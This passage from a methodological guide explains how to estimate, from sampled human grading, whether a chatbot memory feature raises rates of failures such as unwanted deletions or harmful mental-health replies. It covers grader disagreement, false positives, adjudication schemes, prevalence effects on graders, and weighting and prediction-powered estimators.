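The proportional odds assumption could also fail. Suppose that 200 of the 300 deletions in the first example removed a single file and 100 removed a whole folder, and that 65 of the single-file deletions and 55 of the folder deletions drew on memory. Against the same 600 non-failures, the odds ratio is 1.4 for single files (95% interval 1.0 to 2.0) and 3.7 for whole folders (2.4 to 5.7). A single odds ratio would hide that memory matters most for the worst failures, which is what the developer most needs to know. The developer should calculate both odds ratios before relying on the model, so it should not neglect the middle grades to save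 gradings. Nam and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong model to future work.

### When some logged failures are false

A user who reverses a deletion may have asked for it and then changed their mind. Suppose 100 of the 300 logged failures are false alarms like this, and 25 of those 100 drew on memory, the same share as among ordinary transcripts. Of the 200 real failures, 95 would then have drawn on memory, and the odds ratio for real failures would be (95/105) ÷ (150/450), or 2.7. Including the false alarms lowers it to 2.0.

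False alarms can inflate the odds ratio as well as dilute it. For example, memory might make the assistant quicker to carry out a deletion, so more users regret their own instructions. If 60 of the 100 false alarms drew on memory, then only 60 of the 200 real failures did, and the true odds ratio is just 1.3.

If the log is poor enough, the estimated effect nearly disappears. In the running example, only 6% of the classifier's flags in the on arm were real failures. If 40% of the real failures drew on memory and 25% of the other transcripts did, an analyst who treated the flags as failures would find an odds ratio of 1.05 instead of 2.0.

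Readers are already reading every logged failure to see whether it drew on memory, so they can also check whether it was a failure, and the team can drop the false alarms. The team shouldn't move these into the comparison group as ordinary non-failures. Readers graded every false alarm but only one in 1,666 of the other non-failures, so 100 false alarms would make up a seventh of the enlarged group, though they are a far smaller share of the traffic.

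Dropping false alarms leaves fewer failures to analyze, so the team should plan for the loss. With 200 real failures, 95 of which drew on memory, the interval around 2.7 is about 1.9 to 3.8, somewhat wider in relative terms than the original. If readers expect to reject a third of the logged failures, the team needs to start with 450 to end with 300.

The usual designs for this situation apply case-control or balanced sampling to the unverified records. *Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification* notes that these designs are practical and can do better than random sampling, but were not derived to be optimal for a particular estimate. It looks for better designs for a harder case, where the recorded outcome and exposure are both sometimes wrong. The developer would face this case if it also used an automatic guess at whether each answer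 drew on memory.

Reading the logged failures doesn't reveal any that the log missed. As with a classifier, the missed failures don't bias the odds ratio if the log misses the same share of failures with and without memory use. But people may be more likely to notice a deletion when the assistant explains that it remembered something, which would make the odds ratio too high however carefully the readers worked.

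## Grading when experts disagree

Every calculation so far assumes the grader is correct, but qualified people often disagree about the same conversation. When nearly all the transcripts graders read are harmless, even a low rate of mistaken "failure" verdicts can hide most of the feature's effect.

### How often experts disagree

OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time when judging only whether a response was desirable or undesirable. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) measured disagreement in more detail. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, many of whom were at risk of suicide. Three clinicians read each conversation and rated the chatbot on five aspects of safety, such as whether it guided the user to human help. All three gave the same rating 75% of the time, so any two of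 them agreed about 83% of the time. The most common disagreement was between a rating of best practice and one of high potential for harm.

Agreement also depends on the question. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts grade 200 conversations using 21 questions about empathy. They measured agreement with *weighted kappa*, which is 0 if two graders agree no more than chance and 1 if they always agree, with partial credit for near misses. It ranged from 0.11 to 0.84 between pairs of experts, and from 0.17 to 0.86 between the experts and a language model. Experts agreed well on whether a supporter had explored the other person's feelings (a median of 0.76), which usually appears in the text as a question, but poorly on whether the supporter had communicated understanding (0.29). The model agreed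 least with the experts (0.17) on whether a supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions, arguably the question most like a test for failure.

The most pessimistic figures come from *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 chatbot responses on eight five-point scales. Only 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. Their ratings typically differed from the average by 0.60 points for responses on suicide and 0.46 points for responses on attention deficit disorder, so they disagreed substantially about both.

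The wording of the questions may explain some of the contrast with Bentley and colleagues. Their clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, whereas the psychiatrists rated broad qualities such as the severity of potential harm. The 27% would also be low if the responses were all of similar quality, even if the psychiatrists were fairly accurate.

### Why percentage agreement says little about false positives

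Suppose each grader in the running example has 85% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate. Two such graders agree 74.5% of the time when they read a failure (0.85² + 0.15²) and 90.5% of the time when they read a harmless transcript (0.95² + 0.05²). Their overall agreement rate therefore depends on the mix of transcripts they read.

| Share of failures among the transcripts | 50% | 3.1% |
|---|---|---|
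| Agreement between two graders | 82.5% | 90.0% |
| Kappa | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Share of "failure" verdicts that are correct | 94% | 35% |

The graders are equally skilled in both columns. On the off arm's flagged transcripts, 3.1% of which are failures, they agree more often than in the other column, but about two thirds of their "failure" verdicts are wrong. High agreement doesn't show that graders can identify failures, since two graders who never found one would agree 100% of the time.

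Kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce, which is high when one verdict is much more common than the other. Two studies can therefore report the same percentage agreement but very different kappas. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a language model agreed with human graders 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), another model agreed with two experts and their consensus 78–87% of the time, but kappa never rose above 0.39. The study's 100 test dialogues came from categories of unsafe behaviour, so most were probably harmful and chance agreement was probably high.

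A team needs to know its graders' false positive rate, which is how often they mark harmless transcripts as failures. Kappa can't replace this rate either, because kappa depends on how common failures are.

### What grader error does to the risk ratio

In flagged-only grading, graders read 1,000 flagged transcripts from each arm. About 31 are failures in the arm with the feature off, and about 60 in the arm with it on. The number the graders confirm is their sensitivity times the number of failures, plus their false positive rate times the number of harmless transcripts.

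| Expected number | Feature off | Feature on |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures confirmed | 26 | 51 |
| Harmless transcripts marked as failures | 48 | 47 |
| All "failure" verdicts | 75 | 98 |
| Scaled up to all flagged transcripts | 193 | 261 |

The estimated risk ratio is 261 ÷ 193, or 1.35, when the true ratio is 2.0. The 95% interval would run from about 1.0 to 1.8, which excludes the true value. Grading more transcripts would narrow the interval around 1.35 without moving it toward 2.0.

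False positives cause all of this error. They add nearly the same number to both arms, which pulls the ratio towards 1. Missed failures cancel out of the ratio as long as graders miss the same fraction in each arm. With 85% sensitivity and no false positives, the ratio would still be 2.0. Halving the false positive rate to 2.5% would raise the estimate from 1.35 to 1.52.

The size of the bias can vary widely for the same published agreement figure. Suppose half the responses in a test set are failures. Each of the three kinds of grader below would then agree with a colleague of the same kind about 74% of the time, the middle of OpenAI's range.

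| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Estimated risk ratio (true value 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 15% | 1.15 |
| 69% | 5% | 1.31 |
| 50% | 1% | 1.62 |

A team hiring graders to estimate a ratio should prefer people who rarely mark a harmless transcript as a failure, even if they miss many real failures. The best graders for this comparison miss half of them. Hiring this way would be dangerous for a team trying to find users who need help.

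### Asking for a second vote

The remedy that needs the fewest extra gradings is to have a second grader read only the transcripts that the first marked as failures, and count a failure only if both agree. *Tiny Moves* (2026) uses the same strict rule to set a human standard for a language-model judge, counting an error only when two annotators flag it independently. In the running example, the first graders mark 75 + 98 transcripts as failures, so a second reading adds about 173 gradings.

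If the graders err independently, the chance that both mark a harmless transcript as a failure is 0.05², or 0.25%, and the chance that both recognise a real failure is 0.85², or 72%. Graders then confirm about 25 failures with the feature off and 46 with it on, and only about two in each arm are false. The estimated risk ratio is 1.90, with an interval of about 1.2 to 3.1, compared with 1.3 to 3.1 for perfect graders.

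Independence is a strong assumption, because some harmless transcripts look like failures to nearly everyone. For example, if a user quotes a character from their own novel and nothing in the transcript mentions the novel, the assistant's reply might seem to endorse a delusion. The next table assumes that a certain share of each grader's false positives comes from transcripts that would mislead every grader, and that the rest are independent errors.

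| Share of false positives that all graders would make | Estimated risk ratio after two votes |
|---|---|
| None | 1.90 |
| 10% | 1.77 |
| 25% | 1.62 |
| 50% | 1.47 |
| All | 1.32 |

If graders share all their false positives, the second vote removes real failures but no false ones, so the estimate becomes slightly worse than the original 1.35.

A second round of grading may not reveal errors that graders share. If errors are independent, the second graders confirm about 71 of the 173 transcripts. If half the false positives are shared, they confirm about 115, so agreement is higher even though the estimate is worse.

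Language models provide the clearest measurements of shared error. Kohli, in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions that 100 people had each answered. Together, the nine models provided about as much information as two independent votes. By a standard formula, that would happen if the errors of any two models had a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, a panel of any size would provide no more information than 2.3 independent votes. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) found that a single model judged responses to users with psychosis slightly better than a jury of models did.

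Clinicians may share fewer errors than models do, but those from the same clinic or training programme probably share some. A team can reduce this overlap by choosing a second grader with a different background. It can also give graders context such as earlier conversations, since graders who lack the same information will be misled in the same way.

### Other ways to settle disagreements

Many teams have three people grade every transcript and take the majority verdict. In the running example, this requires 4,000 more gradings, or about 2,200 if the third person reads only the transcripts on which the first two disagree. The estimated risk ratio is 1.81, lower than the 1.90 from the second vote, which requires far fewer gradings. Majority voting recovers failures that one grader missed, raising sensitivity to 94%, but sensitivity cancels out of the ratio. The false positive rate is still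 0.7%, nearly three times the rate when two votes must agree.

In *expert adjudication*, a more experienced person makes the final decision. If a senior clinician with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate reads the 173 first-round positives, the estimate rises to 1.98. The gain depends on the senior clinician being more accurate, which seniority doesn't guarantee. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, one of the three raters for each conversation was a psychologist with a doctorate. The three split two to one in 113 cases, and the psychologist was outvoted in only 7 of them, compared with about 38 expected by chance. Using the psychologist's verdict instead of the majority's would therefore have changed very few ratings.

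Dawid and Skene proposed a statistical alternative in 1979. Their *latent-class model* treats each transcript's true status as unknown and estimates it from the pattern of votes, along with the failure rate and each grader's error rates. The calculation starts from a guess about each transcript, such as the majority verdict. It then estimates every grader's sensitivity and false positive rate, and uses those rates to calculate the probability that each transcript is a failure. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

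The model uses the vote split and each arm's failure rate, both of which a majority vote ignores. With the error rates in the example, when two of three graders call a flagged transcript a failure, the chance that they are right is 59% in the off arm and 74% in the on arm, where failures are more common. If all three call it a failure, the chance is above 99% in both arms. Adding up these probabilities instead of counting majorities would recover the true ratio of 2.0. The model has to allow each arm its own failure rate, because a single shared rate would pull the two estimates together.

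However, the standard model assumes that graders err independently once the true status is fixed. If a transcript misleads all the graders, the model treats their agreement as strong evidence of a failure. Three graders can produce eight patterns of votes, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns (one failure rate, three sensitivities and three false positive rates), so it can nearly always fit the data, and the votes provide no further information to test the assumption.

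Two graders are not enough to estimate the failure rate and their own error rates in a single arm, because their grades provide three numbers and there are five unknowns. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two graders are enough if they grade two populations with different rates of disease and make errors at the same rates in both. A developer's two arms could serve as the two populations, but the failure rates in the flagged piles are 3% and 6%, too close together to estimate the error rates well. If the feature has no effect, the two failure rates are the same and the method can't estimate the error rates at all.

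The last option is to have trusted experts re-grade a random subset and use their verdicts to correct everyone else's. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues describe how Pinterest does this for its language-model labels. If *r* is the labeller's sensitivity and *f* its false positive rate, a true rate θ is measured as *r*θ + *f*(1 − θ). Solving for θ gives (measured rate − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*). When a team compares two arms with the same graders, *r* − *f* cancels, so the team needs only *f* to correct the ratio of the measured rates.

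In the running example, graders mark 7.5% of the off arm's flagged transcripts as failures and 9.8% of the on arm's. Subtracting the true *f* of 5% from each and scaling up gives the correct ratio of 2.0. But if the team estimates *f* as 4%, the ratio is 1.7, and if it estimates 6%, about 2.6. To know *f* to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, the trusted experts would have to re-grade about 1,800 harmless transcripts, which is nearly the whole sample.

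Re-grading the 173 positives is far more efficient than re-grading a random sample, because the false positives are all among them. This is two-phase sampling again, with the first grader's verdicts used to choose which transcripts to re-grade. A small random re-grade still helps to detect serious problems, such as a grader who has misunderstood the definition. When its measured rate jumps, Pinterest combines the approaches by labeling the same items again and sending the positives that most influence the estimate to specialists.

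### More transcripts or more graders

A team with 2,000 gradings can grade many transcripts once each or fewer transcripts several times each. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, with enough total labels, labeling many items once identifies the more accurate of two classifiers more reliably than taking a majority vote on each of fewer items.

In a simplified version of the argument, each label is correct with probability *q*. Taking the majority of three labels per item then multiplies the average measured gap between the classifiers by 1 + 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 1.5. Labelling three times as many items instead helps more, because it divides the random error by √3, or about 1.73. Dorner and Hardt add that voting gains nothing if some items are always labelled correctly and the others never are. Their rule can fail if the errors systematically favour the worse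 classifier, or if new items are expensive to obtain.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports the same pattern in practice. Rankings were consistently more stable in studies with one rating per document than in studies with two ratings on half as many documents.

These results concern which system is better, but a developer also wants to know how much better. Single votes usually indicate the right direction but understate the size of the difference. The table compares three ways to use 2,000 gradings in the running example, assuming errors are independent.

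| Plan | Transcripts per arm | Estimated risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 1,000 | 1.35 | 1.0 to 1.8 |
| Majority of three votes each | 333 | 1.81 | 0.9 to 3.7 |
| One vote each, and a second on positives | 920 | 1.90 | 1.1 to 3.2 |

One vote per transcript is slightly better than three for detecting that the feature makes things worse, as Dorner and Hardt would predict. Re-grading the positives is better for both purposes. Their theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares plans that give every item the same number of labels.

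Using more graders per transcript can be worthwhile if the team wants to know how opinion divides. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated comparisons between models based on five sets of human ratings. For every set, at least one measure of performance gave reliable results with no more than 1,000 ratings in total, and the reliable plan with the fewest total ratings almost always used more than ten per item. Extra raters helped most when the measure compared the full spread of opinions instead of the most common answer.

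The number of graders matters as well as the number of votes. If three clinicians grade everything, grading more transcripts will not show whether another three would have applied the same standard. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), changing how the analysis resampled ratings raised the number needed from 500 to 2,500 for several measures. A developer that wants its result to hold for clinicians in general should spread the work over more of them, even if each transcript still gets one or two votes.

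A developer could also use a language model as one of the graders. *AltRA-Test* (2026) recommends checking such a model on at least 100 items with three human annotations each, and suggests that larger panels may be needed where people often disagree. But a random sample of 100 flagged transcripts would contain only about five failures, so the test would provide little evidence of whether the model can recognise them.

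### How the mix of transcripts affects graders

A grader's standard can shift depending on the other transcripts in the batch. Suppose an ambiguous reply has features that are three times as common in failures as in harmless transcripts. If half the batch are failures, the chance that this reply is one is 75%. If 3.1% are, the chance is 9%. A grader who goes by these probabilities will grade the same reply as a failure in the first batch and as harmless in the second.

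Experiments have found that people's judgements do shift, though not always in that direction. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people search cluttered images for tools, a task similar to luggage screening. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, found the opposite. When blue dots became rare, people started to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, they started to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected more of the innocuous ones.

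Feedback may explain the difference. In *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions*, Lyu and colleagues (2021) found that people missed rare targets when they learned after each decision whether they were right, but widened their definition of a target when they didn't. Transcript graders rarely learn whether they were right, so the second pattern seems more likely for them. If so, a pile enriched with likely failures would make them stricter about what counts as a failure, and they would stop counting borderline cases. The effect was measured with coloured dots, and its size may differ among psychiatrists reading conversations.

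A shift in grading standards would change which failures the team counts, and it would bias the ratio directly if it affected one arm more than the other. Failures make up twice as large a share of flagged transcripts in the on arm as in the off arm, so grading one arm after the other would expose graders to different mixes. Grading one score stratum after another would do the same. In the earlier example, 12% of the off arm's 500 highest-scoring flagged transcripts were failures, compared with 1% of the rest.

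The remedy is to shuffle the transcripts from both arms and all strata together before grading. Bentley and colleagues had clinicians rate one chatbot at a time and checked agreement after each batch. Agreement fell slightly, from 0.81 after one batch to 0.77 over all three, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Rating one chatbot at a time was harmless in a study of agreement, but in a comparison of chatbots, any drift in standards would have looked like a difference between them.

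Shuffling also prevents a team from giving one arm to stricter graders. Suppose one grader's false positive rate is 10% and another's is 2%. If the strict grader reads the on arm and the lenient grader reads the off arm, the risk ratio appears to be 3.3, but if they swap, it appears to be 0.6. Each grader should therefore read the same proportion of transcripts from each arm.

Graders shouldn't know which arm a transcript came from or see the classifier's score. If a grader who expects memory to cause harm marks 6% of harmless transcripts as failures in the on arm and 5% in the off arm, a feature with no effect will appear to raise the failure rate by 13%. Removing the label from the transcript won't always hide the arm, because an assistant with memory may mention an earlier conversation. The team can ask graders to guess the arm after each verdict, then check whether off-arm transcripts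 were marked as failures more often when the grader guessed "memory on".

Replayed conversations also need the order of the two replies randomised if graders see them side by side. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), swapping the order of two answers reversed 25–45% of language models' preferences. People may be less sensitive to order, but randomising it is easy.

Mixing in some unflagged transcripts also helps keep graders from assuming that every conversation is suspicious. In the off arm, only about one in 25,000 unflagged transcripts is a failure, so nearly every "failure" verdict on one is a mistake. If graders mark 12 of 400 as failures, their false positive rate on unflagged transcripts is about 3%. The rate is probably higher on flagged transcripts because those look more like failures.

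The second round needs the same care. About 45% of the 173 first-round positives are real failures, compared with under 5% of the original pile. A second grader who knows that the first grader marked these transcripts as failures may defer to that judgment, in which case the two votes would not be independent. Mixing in transcripts that the first grader marked as harmless, without saying which are which, makes this less likely but requires more gradings.

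### Error about a fact, or a real difference in judgement

All the corrections above assume that each transcript either is a failure or isn't, so when graders disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Kim (2026) makes a similar assumption in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, which treats expert ratings as the gold standard for a well-defined quality when planning how many a study needs. This is reasonable when graders are checking, for example, whether the assistant gave a crisis number, but less so when they are judging whether a reply was too warm towards someone with a delusion.

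Jafari and colleagues interviewed their three psychiatrists and concluded that they were consistently applying different clinical philosophies. They disagreed most about whether responses made an AI's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave high marks only if the system reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be providing therapy. In 96% of the cases where the more lenient psychiatrist gave a response 4 out of 5, the stricter one gave it 2. Random mistakes are unlikely to have produced that pattern, but three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each philosophy is.

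If disagreement reflects real differences in judgement, the natural quantity to measure is the share of qualified experts who would call a transcript a failure. The developer can average this share over each arm and divide one average by the other. A single vote from a randomly chosen expert estimates the share without bias, so the estimate needs no correction for false positives. The 1.35 from single votes would then correctly measure a different quantity, which is how much more likely a random expert is to object to a flagged conversation in the on arm, after allowing for the number of flags. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) makes the same distinction between recovering a true label, as Dawid and Skene do, and matching the distribution of human answers.

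This quantity is harder to estimate for all traffic than for flagged transcripts, because classifiers that find likely failures may miss conversations to which one expert in 1,000 would object. If one expert in 1,000 would object to a typical unflagged conversation, those objections would outnumber the ones from flagged conversations in both arms, and the ratio for all traffic would fall to about 1.1.

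A developer can also define a failure as a transcript that most qualified experts would call a failure. This definition brings back a yes-or-no answer and makes majority voting appropriate, provided the graders are representative of the profession. But a reply that 45% of psychiatrists consider dangerous would then count as harmless.

It is often better to settle the disagreement in the written definition. Graders can record separately whether the assistant said it was an AI and whether it suggested professional help. Psychiatrists who disagree about which behavior is important could still agree on whether each occurred, and the team could calculate a risk ratio for each standard. Clearer wording doesn't guarantee better grading, though. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the instructions made language-model judges agree more with one another but no more with people.

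Some standards are so strict that they leave little room to measure an increase in failures. The stricter psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 for making the AI's limits clear. If the team counted every such score as a failure and 92% of the off arm's responses failed, the risk ratio could not exceed 1/0.92, or 1.09.

The team should therefore keep each grader's verdicts separate. In two of the four datasets that *Whose Gold?* examined, they had not been kept separate. Suppose that, among the same 1,000 flagged transcripts per arm, a strict grader finds 90 failures with memory off and 110 with it on, while a lenient grader finds 25 and 52. After scaling up to all the flags, the on-to-off ratios are about 1.3 for the strict grader and 2.1 for the lenient one. Averaging them would hide the possibility that memory mainly adds serious failures that even a lenient grader recognises. The team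 can check this by seeing whether the strict grader also marked the lenient grader's 77 failures.

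## Estimating the effect from the graded sample

Suppose the developer in the running example has settled its graders' disagreements and now has 2,000 final verdicts. From each arm, graders read 800 flagged transcripts and 200 unflagged ones, chosen at random. They confirmed 25 failures with the feature off and 48 with it on, all among the flagged transcripts. Several methods can turn these counts into failure rates and a risk ratio. The more elaborate ones also use the classifier's scores for the 998,000 transcripts nobody read, but those scores improve the estimates little when failures are rare.

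### Weighting the graded transcripts

The simplest estimator is the *stratified mean*, which is the scaling-up of each stratum's failures from earlier sections, written as a rate:

failure rate = sum over strata of (transcripts in stratum ÷ transcripts in arm) × (failures found ÷ transcripts graded)

In the off arm, 25 of the 800 graded transcripts from the flagged stratum were failures. Applying that rate to all 2,580 flagged transcripts gives about 81 failures, and the unflagged stratum adds none. In the on arm, 48 of 800 were failures, which gives about 160 among 2,659 flagged transcripts. The estimated risk ratio is 1.98. The method assumes only that graders read a random sample of each stratum, and it suits any design with a few large strata.

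If every transcript has its own inclusion probability, as in Pinterest's system, there are no strata to average over. *Inverse-probability weighting*, which Horvitz and Thompson proposed in 1952, handles this case. Writing π for a transcript's inclusion probability, the estimate is

failure rate = (1/N) × sum of 1/π over the confirmed failures,

where N is the number of transcripts in the arm. In the off arm, each flagged failure counts as 3.2 (2,580/800), and an unflagged one would count as 2,487. With two strata the answer is the same as before, 81.

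*Weighted logistic regression* is useful when the developer has to adjust for something, such as how heavily people used the system before they turned memory on, or wants to know whether the effect differs between groups. The model is again that the log odds of failure are α + βx + γz, where x marks the on arm and z marks, say, heavy users. Let y be 1 for a confirmed failure and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability the model predicts. The software chooses α, β and γ so that

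sum over graded transcripts of (1/π) × (y − p) = 0,

and so that the same sum is zero when it covers only the on arm, or only heavy users. In other words, predicted and observed failures have to match in total and within each group, after each graded transcript has counted 1/π times.

As in the balanced design, ignoring the sampling distorts the odds ratio if the team sampled the arms differently. Suppose graders read 500 flagged and 500 unflagged transcripts from the off arm, but 900 flagged and 100 unflagged from the on arm. They can expect to find failures in 1.6% of the off-arm transcripts and 5.4% of the on-arm transcripts. An unweighted regression would give an odds ratio of 3.6, while the weighted one would give 2.0.

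The analyst also has to use survey software or robust standard errors. A program that treats the weights as counts of real observations will compute an interval that is far too narrow, as if graders had confirmed 81 failures in the off arm instead of 25.

A logistic regression estimates an odds ratio, which is nearly equal to the risk ratio when failures are this rare. To calculate the risk ratio itself, the analyst can use the fitted model to predict the failure rate across all transcripts with the feature on and then with it off, and divide the first rate by the second. *Marginal generalized raking with parametric working models* (2026) describes this kind of two-step calculation for two-phase samples.

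### Using the scores of ungraded transcripts

The estimates so far have used only the number of ungraded transcripts. The *mean score method*, which Pepe, Reilly and Fleming published in 1994, fills in their missing grades. ("Score" here means a record's contribution to a regression, not a classifier's score.) Each ungraded transcript gets the average result of the graded transcripts that share its phase-one records. In the off arm, 25 of the 800 graded flagged transcripts were failures, or 3.1%, so each of the 1,780 ungraded flagged transcripts counts as 3.1% of a failure. Together they add 56 failures to the 25 that graders confirmed, which gives 81, the same total as before. In a regression, each ungraded transcript enters twice, as a failure with weight 3.1% and as a non-failure with weight 96.9%. This lets the regression use everything phase one recorded about the ungraded transcripts,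 such as their arm and the user's past activity.

The mean score method needs a modest number of phase-one groups, with enough graded transcripts in each. Exact classifier scores would create far too many groups. An analyst can instead let some model predict each transcript's chance of failure, m, and then correct the predictions:

failure rate = (1/N) × [sum of m over all transcripts + sum of (y − m)/π over graded transcripts]

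The first sum adds up the predictions as if they were correct. The second estimates their total error from the graded transcripts. If m is zero everywhere, the formula reduces to inverse-probability weighting.

Doubly robust estimation, prediction-powered inference and generalised raking all amount to this formula, though they grew up in different literatures.

In *doubly robust* estimation, m comes from a model that predicts grades from the phase-one records. The method is called doubly robust because the estimate will be right in large samples if either the predictions or the inclusion probabilities are right. A developer that drew its own sample knows the probabilities, so bad predictions can make the estimate less precise but can't bias it. For this reason, Kim recommends the method to teams that combine human ratings with a language model's.

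Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced *prediction-powered inference* (PPI) in 2023. It takes m from an existing machine-learning model and, in its original form, assumes that every item had the same chance of being graded. Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that survey statisticians had published the same formula in 1976. A later version, PPI++, multiplies the predictions by a number λ chosen to minimise the variance. Its counterpart in survey sampling is the generalised regression estimator. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) show in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that the original method is the doubly robust formula with a constant π.

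*Generalised raking* adjusts the weights to match phase-one totals while keeping each weight as close as possible to 1/π. Suppose half of the off arm's 2,580 flagged transcripts are long conversations, but the 800 that graders read happen to include 360 long ones and 440 short ones. Raking raises the weight of each long conversation from 3.2 to 3.6 (1,290/360) and lowers the weight of each short one to 2.9 (1,290/440). If 15 of the 25 failures occurred in long conversations, the estimate rises from 81 failures to 83.

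The common formula also gives 83. Here m predicts 4.2% for every long conversation and 2.3% for every short one, which are the failure rates among the graded conversations in each group. These predictions add up to 83, and their errors on the graded transcripts cancel out. With numerical variables, the two methods may agree only approximately, and only in large samples.

Raking is convenient for regression because the analyst can rake the weights once and then run an ordinary weighted analysis. *Addressing errors in multiple variables using generalized raking and cumulative probability models* (2026) does this with health records on mothers' weight gain, after reviewers had checked a sample of them. The best quantity to match is a prediction of each record's influence function, which measures how much the record affects the estimate of the coefficient of interest.

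Raking can't correct for a badly chosen regression, though. It estimates the coefficient that the regression would give if graders had read every transcript, which may not be the feature's causal effect. *Efficient Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimators for Two-Phase Design Problems* (2026) simulated a case where the two differ. As the sample grew, the share of raking's 95% intervals that contained the causal effect fell towards zero, because the intervals narrowed around the regression coefficient instead.

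### Ways to misuse the correction

The original prediction-powered formula gives badly wrong estimates for a sample chosen by score. Suppose the prediction m is the flag itself, 1 or 0. The average prediction in the off arm is 0.5%. Among the 1,000 graded transcripts, 800 have a prediction of 1 but only 25 are failures, so the average error is −77.5%, and adding it to the average prediction gives a failure rate of −77%. Dividing each error by its own π, as the general formula does, restores the estimate of 81 failures. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) presents a weighted version of this kind for surveys with unequal sampling rates.

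Raw flags are also a poor choice of m under random sampling, where the original formula is valid. Using them as m means predicting that every flagged transcript is a failure, but 97% of flagged transcripts in the off arm are not. With 1,000 random gradings, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of about 1,120 failures, compared with 224 for the plain estimate, a 25-fold increase in variance. According to Song and colleagues, correction makes an estimate less precise when the variance of the predictions is more than twice their covariance with the outcome. PPI++ avoids this by shrinking λ, here to 0.031, so that a flag counts as a 3.1% chance of failure.

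Another mistake is to train the prediction model on the same grades that are later used to correct its predictions. The model will fit those grades too well, so its errors will look smaller than they are. In a simulation in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), intervals meant to cover the truth 95% of the time did so about 58% of the time when a tenth of the items had labels. The analyst can avoid this by *cross-fitting*, which means splitting the graded transcripts into, say, five parts and predicting each part with a model trained on the other four. In the simulation, cross-fitting brought coverage close to 95% once a fifth of the items had labels.

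Each arm also needs its own correction. If the team pools the errors from both arms, any difference between the arms in the classifier's average error biases the comparison, and Mozer shows that more grading doesn't reduce that bias.

### Why correction is no substitute for selection

How much a correction helps depends on R², the share of the variance in failure that the predictions explain. If scores are available for far more transcripts than graders can read, correcting the estimate from a random sample multiplies its variance by about 1 − R². For a rare failure and a yes-or-no flag, R² is roughly the sensitivity times the positive predictive value. In the off arm, this is 80% × 3.1%, or 2.5%.

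So with correction, 975 random gradings would give an estimate as precise as 1,000 without it. Even this 2.5% saving is mostly theoretical, because a random 1,000 transcripts from the off arm contain no failures 82% of the time, and PPI++ then sets λ to zero and estimates that the feature-off failure rate is zero. If the developer instead uses the same flag to decide which transcripts to grade, by Neyman allocation, about 260 gradings give an estimate as precise as 1,000 random ones.

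Model ratings can replace far more human ratings when the outcome is common. Kim gives the example of a study that would need 200 ratings if it used only human ones. If a language model also rates 2,000 items, and its ratings explain 70% of the variance in the human ones, 65 human ratings are enough. More model ratings would help little, since the number of human ratings can't fall below 200 × (1 − 0.70), or 60. If the model's ratings explained only 2.5% of the variance, that minimum would be 195.

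Better scores would raise R², but not nearly enough. For rare failures, R² is about equal to the positive predictive value of the group an average failure belongs to, so an R² of 70% would require a typical failure to be in a group where roughly 70% of the transcripts were failures. In the earlier example where the 500 highest-scoring flags contained 60 of the off arm's failures, only 12% of that group were failures, and using those finer scores raises R² only to 7.4%.

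The failures that the classifier missed are again the problem. Their predictions are close to zero, so correction barely reduces their error, and each keeps its weight of 2,487.

When graders read only flagged transcripts, the finer scores also improve the risk ratio estimate more if they are used to choose transcripts than if they are used to correct the estimate. If graders read a random 1,000 of the off arm's 2,580 flagged transcripts, correcting with the finer scores would remove about 6% of the variance that comes from not reading every flagged transcript. Using the scores to choose the 1,000 would remove half of that variance.

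Selecting transcripts by score also leaves less to correct. If the strata are the flagged and unflagged transcripts and m depends only on the flag, m is constant within each stratum and cancels out of the formula. This is why every method above gave 81 until conversation length was included.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured how much information remains after finer stratification. They used existing human judgements of chatbot answers and of whether the evidence cited by 19 question-answering systems supported their answers. In each replay, they revealed a quarter of the human labels. Sorting the items into ten score bins and sampling each bin in proportion to its size reduced the mean squared error. Without the bins, the error was 7% to 62% higher for the chatbot comparisons and nearly three times as high for one of the question-answering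 systems.

But after this stratification, even the best possible linear correction, computed from the full set of human labels, removed only another 1.00% to 5.27% of the error, because stratification and correction used the same information. Without score bins, calibrated corrections removed 4% to 38% of the error in the chatbot comparisons.

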